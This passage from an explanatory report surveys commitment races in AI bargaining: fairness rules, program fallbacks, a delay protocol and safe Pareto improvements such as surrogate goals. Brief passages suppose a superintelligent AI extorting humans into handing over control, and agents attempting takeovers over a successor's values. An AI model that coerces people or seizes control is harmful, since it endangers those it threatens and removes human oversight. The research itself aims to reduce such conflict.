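Kokotajlo answered that an agent that never gives in to threats can still get hurt but can't be exploited, because exploitation means that the exploiter benefits. The participant agreed, but said that an agent that carries out a threat against someone who never gives in isn't obviously an idiot. It may have committed when that looked like a good bet, and then met somebody who wouldn't give way. The participant thought such commitments would be rare, since an agent would need fairly extreme values and little to lose to want to make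 them.

### Disagreement about what is fair

Two players can both refuse unfair demands and still clash if they have different standards of fairness. In Kokotajlo's example of two AIs that go to war, A thought a fair share was 6.7 of the ten units, and B thought it was five. If A demands 6.7 and B uses Yudkowsky's rule, B agrees slightly less than three times in four, so A averages about 5 and B about 2.5. On average, they lose about a quarter of what they could have shared, which is bad but much better than all-out war.

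The rule limits the damage, but it gives A no reason to think B's standard is right. Soto asked why sticking to one's own idea of fairness should persuade the other player to adopt it. The other player might instead punish any idea of fairness that is too far from its own. A critic of the rule made a similar point about the argument "they will refuse high demands, so I should ask for less". The other side can reverse it to "they will insist on a high demand, so I should accept less".

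The critic also doubted that good decision theory would lead all agents to the same standard. Two copies of one program can expect to make the same demand, but different agents may use different decision theories, or consider more than decision theory when the stakes are high. If an agent can make its decision independent of the other's and expects the other to give way, it has a motive to demand more.

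### A claim that superintelligence could easily solve the problem

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a punishment that grows with the size of the disagreement. Two players each commit to a share of a pie without looking at the other's commitment. If both ask for 49%, they have no dispute. If both ask for 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another 0.5% of the pie for every 1% its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment increases the other player's shortfall, which leads to more punishment, but the amounts shrink and both players end up with 47%.

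The extra punishment discourages players from demanding too much. If a player only destroyed the excess, the other could ask for 70% in case it met somebody who would accept 30%, and would still get 49% if the player it met refused.

The same formula leaves both players with much less when the overlap is larger. If both ask for 55%, each gets 35%; if both ask for 60%, each gets 20%; and if both ask for two-thirds, neither gets anything. In the dispute over whether A should get five units or 6.7, A would get about 3.3 units and B about 1.7, so a disagreement over 1.7 units would destroy half the resource. The post's author expected superintelligent agents to predict each other's standards well enough to keep the overlap small.

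The author also thought that agents had plenty of time to choose, since an agent only needs to commit before it reads the other's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too long for others to follow. The day after posting, the author put the chance that the solution would work at 75% rather than higher, because an agent might accidentally imagine another agent accurately enough to be influenced by it.

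Three days later, the author described a more serious flaw. Suppose an agent refuses all threats, except that it gives way to an opponent that committed before realizing the agent would make this exception. The exception saves the agent from pointless fights, and it doesn't encourage anyone to commit, because it excludes everyone who was influenced by it. But if sensible agents make this exception, an opponent can still win by committing rashly, as long as it doesn't know that this is a winning strategy. Yudkowsky's "crazy reasoning" from 2009 would work the same way.

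A commenter argued for refusing even these opponents. The refusal is directed at whoever decided to create the committed agent, even if only the agent remains. If schemers could profit by turning themselves into agents that look innocently stubborn, most stubborn agents would soon be former schemers, and others would learn to refuse them all. The author thought this might be a better argument than the original, but was less sure that races would end fairly. The argument requires a simple agent to be influenced by how a much more complex one will respond. The author first thought this was impossible, then suggested that the complex agent's decision might come from simpler algorithms that the simple agent could imagine.

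By 2026, the author had repeated the pie example in a comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, but said they no longer believed the rest of the post.

### How close this comes to a solution

Dai's main objection was that Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, and Dai didn't know how to turn this into a decision theory, even an informal one. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and other people seemed to have got stuck in about the same place. He thought it equally plausible that there is no neat solution, and that agents would make the best commitments they could as quickly as possible, or mix racing to commit with trade and cooperation.

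Yudkowsky accepted much of this and agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. He said he was describing properties that a solution should have, which rule out some naive proposals, and not claiming to derive the solution from first principles. His argument is therefore best read as a reason to doubt that the faster player must win. He compared it to his early doubts about the Prisoner's Dilemma. He developed TDT because he didn't believe that two perfectly rational beings who knew all about each other could do no better than defect.

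Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle commitment races well, but he worried that people might build something less rational. Anyone who asks experts today for a theory of rational choice is likely to get causal decision theory or Nash equilibrium, and an agent built on either will give the best reply to a commitment. An AI might also pick up this way of thinking early and get caught in a race before it can change itself.

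He was still fairly optimistic. Real agents, whether animals or AIs, rarely start out caring only about expected consequences, and they often have learned or evolved defenses against exploitation. Once an agent understands commitment races, it has a reason to keep these defenses. Each agent that keeps them leaves everyone else with less to gain from bullying.

Kokotajlo also suggested building the defense into the agent, which could check each plan it considers and reject those in which somebody is exploiting it. A cleverer opponent might look for a scheme that this check misses, but the agent could treat signs of such a search as exploitation too. Agents could also draw on human history, since many cultures have developed oaths and standards of fairness that let people with different interests get along.

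One reply was that people are bad at resisting threats. Governments often negotiate with terrorists, for example, and an AI that learns from people or defers to them may be no better. Kokotajlo agreed that people are bad at this, but pointed out that society mostly works anyway. Most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. The other participant feared that AI would remove some of the limits on exploitation. A human exploiter has to keep victims alive and reasonably content, but a superintelligent one could demand that its victims build an AI that serves it and hand over control. Kokotajlo didn't claim that his reasons solved the problem, and it remained one of his main priorities.

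### Programs that look for a joint plan first

If the players can read each other's programs, they can build in a refusal to reward whoever commits first. In a discussion of Soto's argument, a commenter proposed that each program start by looking for a joint plan that both sides consider good. In Chicken, the plan could be a fair lottery over who goes straight, which gives each driver an average payoff of 0.

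If the programs can't agree on a plan, each uses a fallback. A's program works out what B would have received under the plan A considers best, and holds B's average payoff slightly below this. Within that limit, it gets A the highest average it can. Suppose the limit is -0.1 and B's program always goes straight. A's program then goes straight 10% of the time, so B averages -0.1 and A averages -1.9. B would have done better to submit a program that accepts the lottery and makes this easy for A's program to recognize.

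The fallback is Yudkowsky's rule with an extra penalty. It punishes less harshly than the program-equilibrium strategies described earlier, which go straight every time if the other program is unacceptable. The players therefore lose less when their programs fail to agree by mistake.

Soto asked why a driver would still go straight after learning that the other driver is committed. He thought the main reason would be that the driver cares about fairness for its own sake, or about what happens in situations that may not be real. The commenter answered that the driver may exist only in the other driver's prediction, made before the other driver decides. By being willing to crash in the predicted situation, the driver can prevent that situation from becoming real.

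To use these programs, each side must be able to read the other's code, and both need similar ideas of a good outcome. Suppose A favors an even lottery, but B favors one in which B wins 60% of the time. Under B's plan, B averages 0.2 and A averages -0.2. If each program then holds the other player 0.1 below what its own player considers fair, B gets at most -0.1 and A at most -0.3. Both would have preferred either lottery. To set the size of its punishment, each program also has to predict the other's fallback, which brings back the regress that the joint plan was meant to avoid.

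### A delay before commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol deals with commitments that players make before learning of each other's. Players publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each one arrived. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and until then the player can withdraw it. In Chicken, this would be like giving a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel a short time to take it back.

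Suppose A commits to going straight one second after the race begins. B hasn't seen this and does the same a second later. Without a delay, they would crash. Under the protocol:

- During the delay, each driver sends the system a final decision in a coded form that nobody else can read.
- The driver who committed later may make this decision depend on the earlier driver's. B can therefore decide to withdraw if A doesn't.
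- The drivers reveal their decisions once the delay is over. If A has decided not to withdraw, A goes straight and B swerves.

The secrecy prevents a second race. If A could prove early that it wouldn't withdraw, both drivers would hurry to do so. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision too soon cancel the commitment, so a driver who reveals its decision to an opponent lets that opponent cancel its commitment.

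B could still refuse to withdraw and hope that A will back down. But both drivers know who came first, and only B can choose a conditional decision that avoids a crash whatever A does. The proposal relies on this difference to make everyone expect the later driver to yield, much as the drivers of the red and blue cars could use color.

The delay also leaves time to find a better deal. In the proposal's version of Chicken, winning is worth 10 and losing is worth -20. B offers a deal in which both drivers stop, and B publicly admits that A is the braver driver and pays A one point. This gives A 11 and B -1, so both do better than if A won and B lost. An extra rule lets A withdraw on the condition that B keeps this promise. With the payoffs used in this report, the deal wouldn't help, because a win and a loss add up to 0, the same as when both swerve.

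The protocol doesn't remove the advantage of committing first, and it can give the win to a driver who was only a second faster. It is meant to limit the race to the opening moments and prevent a crash afterwards. It works only if both sides already use the same system, accept its clock and can't make equally convincing commitments elsewhere. According to the proposal, this last condition is probably the hardest to meet. A player might also get around the secrecy by announcing a decision publicly and paying a trusted agent to submit it. No shared clock can record a commitment that an agent made in its own reasoning before it had heard of the system.

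A player could also try to create a delay on its own. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni describes an agent that wants to use a sophisticated bargaining program but can't yet prove that it will. Until it can, it might refuse to receive news of other agents' commitments, to show that an early demand can't influence it. Like driving blindfolded, this is risky because the other agent may do the same.

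### Making conflict cheaper without changing the demands

Players who are willing to withdraw a commitment may worry that others will exploit that willingness. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same. Each could have promised to back down if the demands proved incompatible. But each might prefer an unconditional demand because it fears that the other would see this promise and ask for more.

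In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk sets out plans to research a different remedy, the safe Pareto improvement. This is a change in how the players bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The idea comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), who considered players who send representatives to play a game for them. They asked whether the players could agree on new instructions that guarantee everyone at least as good a result as telling the representatives to play the original game as well as they can.

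In Chicken, the drivers could agree that if both go straight, they will stop in time and each pay a fine worth 2 points. This helps them only if they keep driving as if they would really crash. Suppose they would otherwise have played the mixed equilibrium, in which each goes straight 10% of the time and averages -0.1. If they still go straight 10% of the time, they clash in 1% of races and each averages -0.02. But if they take the smaller penalty into account when choosing how to drive, each goes straight half the time in the new equilibrium and averages -0.5.

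DiGiovanni describes several ways to achieve this. One is a surrogate goal, which an agent gives to its successor to draw threats away from what the agent values. Suppose an extortionist might threaten to burn down a factory. The owner could hand the negotiations to an AI that cares slightly more about a worthless shed than about the factory. As long as the AI is just as likely to pay to save the shed, the extortionist loses nothing by threatening the shed instead, and if the negotiations fail, the shed burns rather than the factory.

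Players can also simulate the conflict and honor the result instead of fighting. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can check afterwards. In one form of the idea, the players agree in advance how each possible result of a substitute game will settle the real one, and then play the substitute game.

Players can also renegotiate after their demands clash. In DiGiovanni's example, two agents, A and B, are negotiating over which values a superintelligent successor will have. A's program demands a 50% share. B's demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, the programs make the same demands as before, but if these are incompatible, both propose that each side attempt a takeover without the device. Because the proposals match, both sides follow them. The resulting conflict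 is less destructive, and neither side had to lower its demand to make it so.

The main advantage over fixed standards of fairness is that the players don't have to agree on a fair split, though they still have to agree on which less harmful outcome to use. If one side proposes a simulated war and the other a coin toss, they have a new bargaining problem.

A player may also fear that agreeing to a less harmful form of conflict will encourage the other side to demand more. The player could agree only if the other side's demands don't depend on whether the player takes part, but DiGiovanni points out that this may not be enough. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its opponent takes part, but only because it expected the opponent to take part. If it had known from the start that the opponent would refuse, it would have demanded 50%. Researchers haven't settled whether an agent's demands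 must also be unaffected by what it expected the opponent to do. A player might also opt out to signal aggressiveness, according to a post mentioned in *Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of publications.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses Chicken as an example of a game in which players may fail to coordinate. It gives conditions under which each player would choose to use a method that leaves nobody worse off than if they had given in completely. In Chicken, each driver then gets at least -1 instead of -10. The method replaces a crash only with outcomes that are no better for the other driver than swerving would have been, so it doesn't make aggression more attractive. A summary of the work, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, describes the result as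 applying to agents that are sufficiently transparent to each other.

That transparency is demanding, because each player has to verify how the other's program would have behaved against a different opponent, as well as what it does now. Each also has to believe that a player who opts out won't bargain harder against those who take part. The published results assume that the players commit independently. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests the core argument doesn't need this assumption, but that the argument needs a more careful check without it, because a player who can announce a commitment first has different incentives.

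Surrogate goals might need less verification, since the other side may only have to confirm that an agent's goals have changed. But they arguably work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first, knowing that a surrogate will later absorb any threats, has less reason to keep those demands low. An AI that hurries to commit to a demand may therefore lose the chance to use a surrogate goal, even if both sides would have been better off with one.
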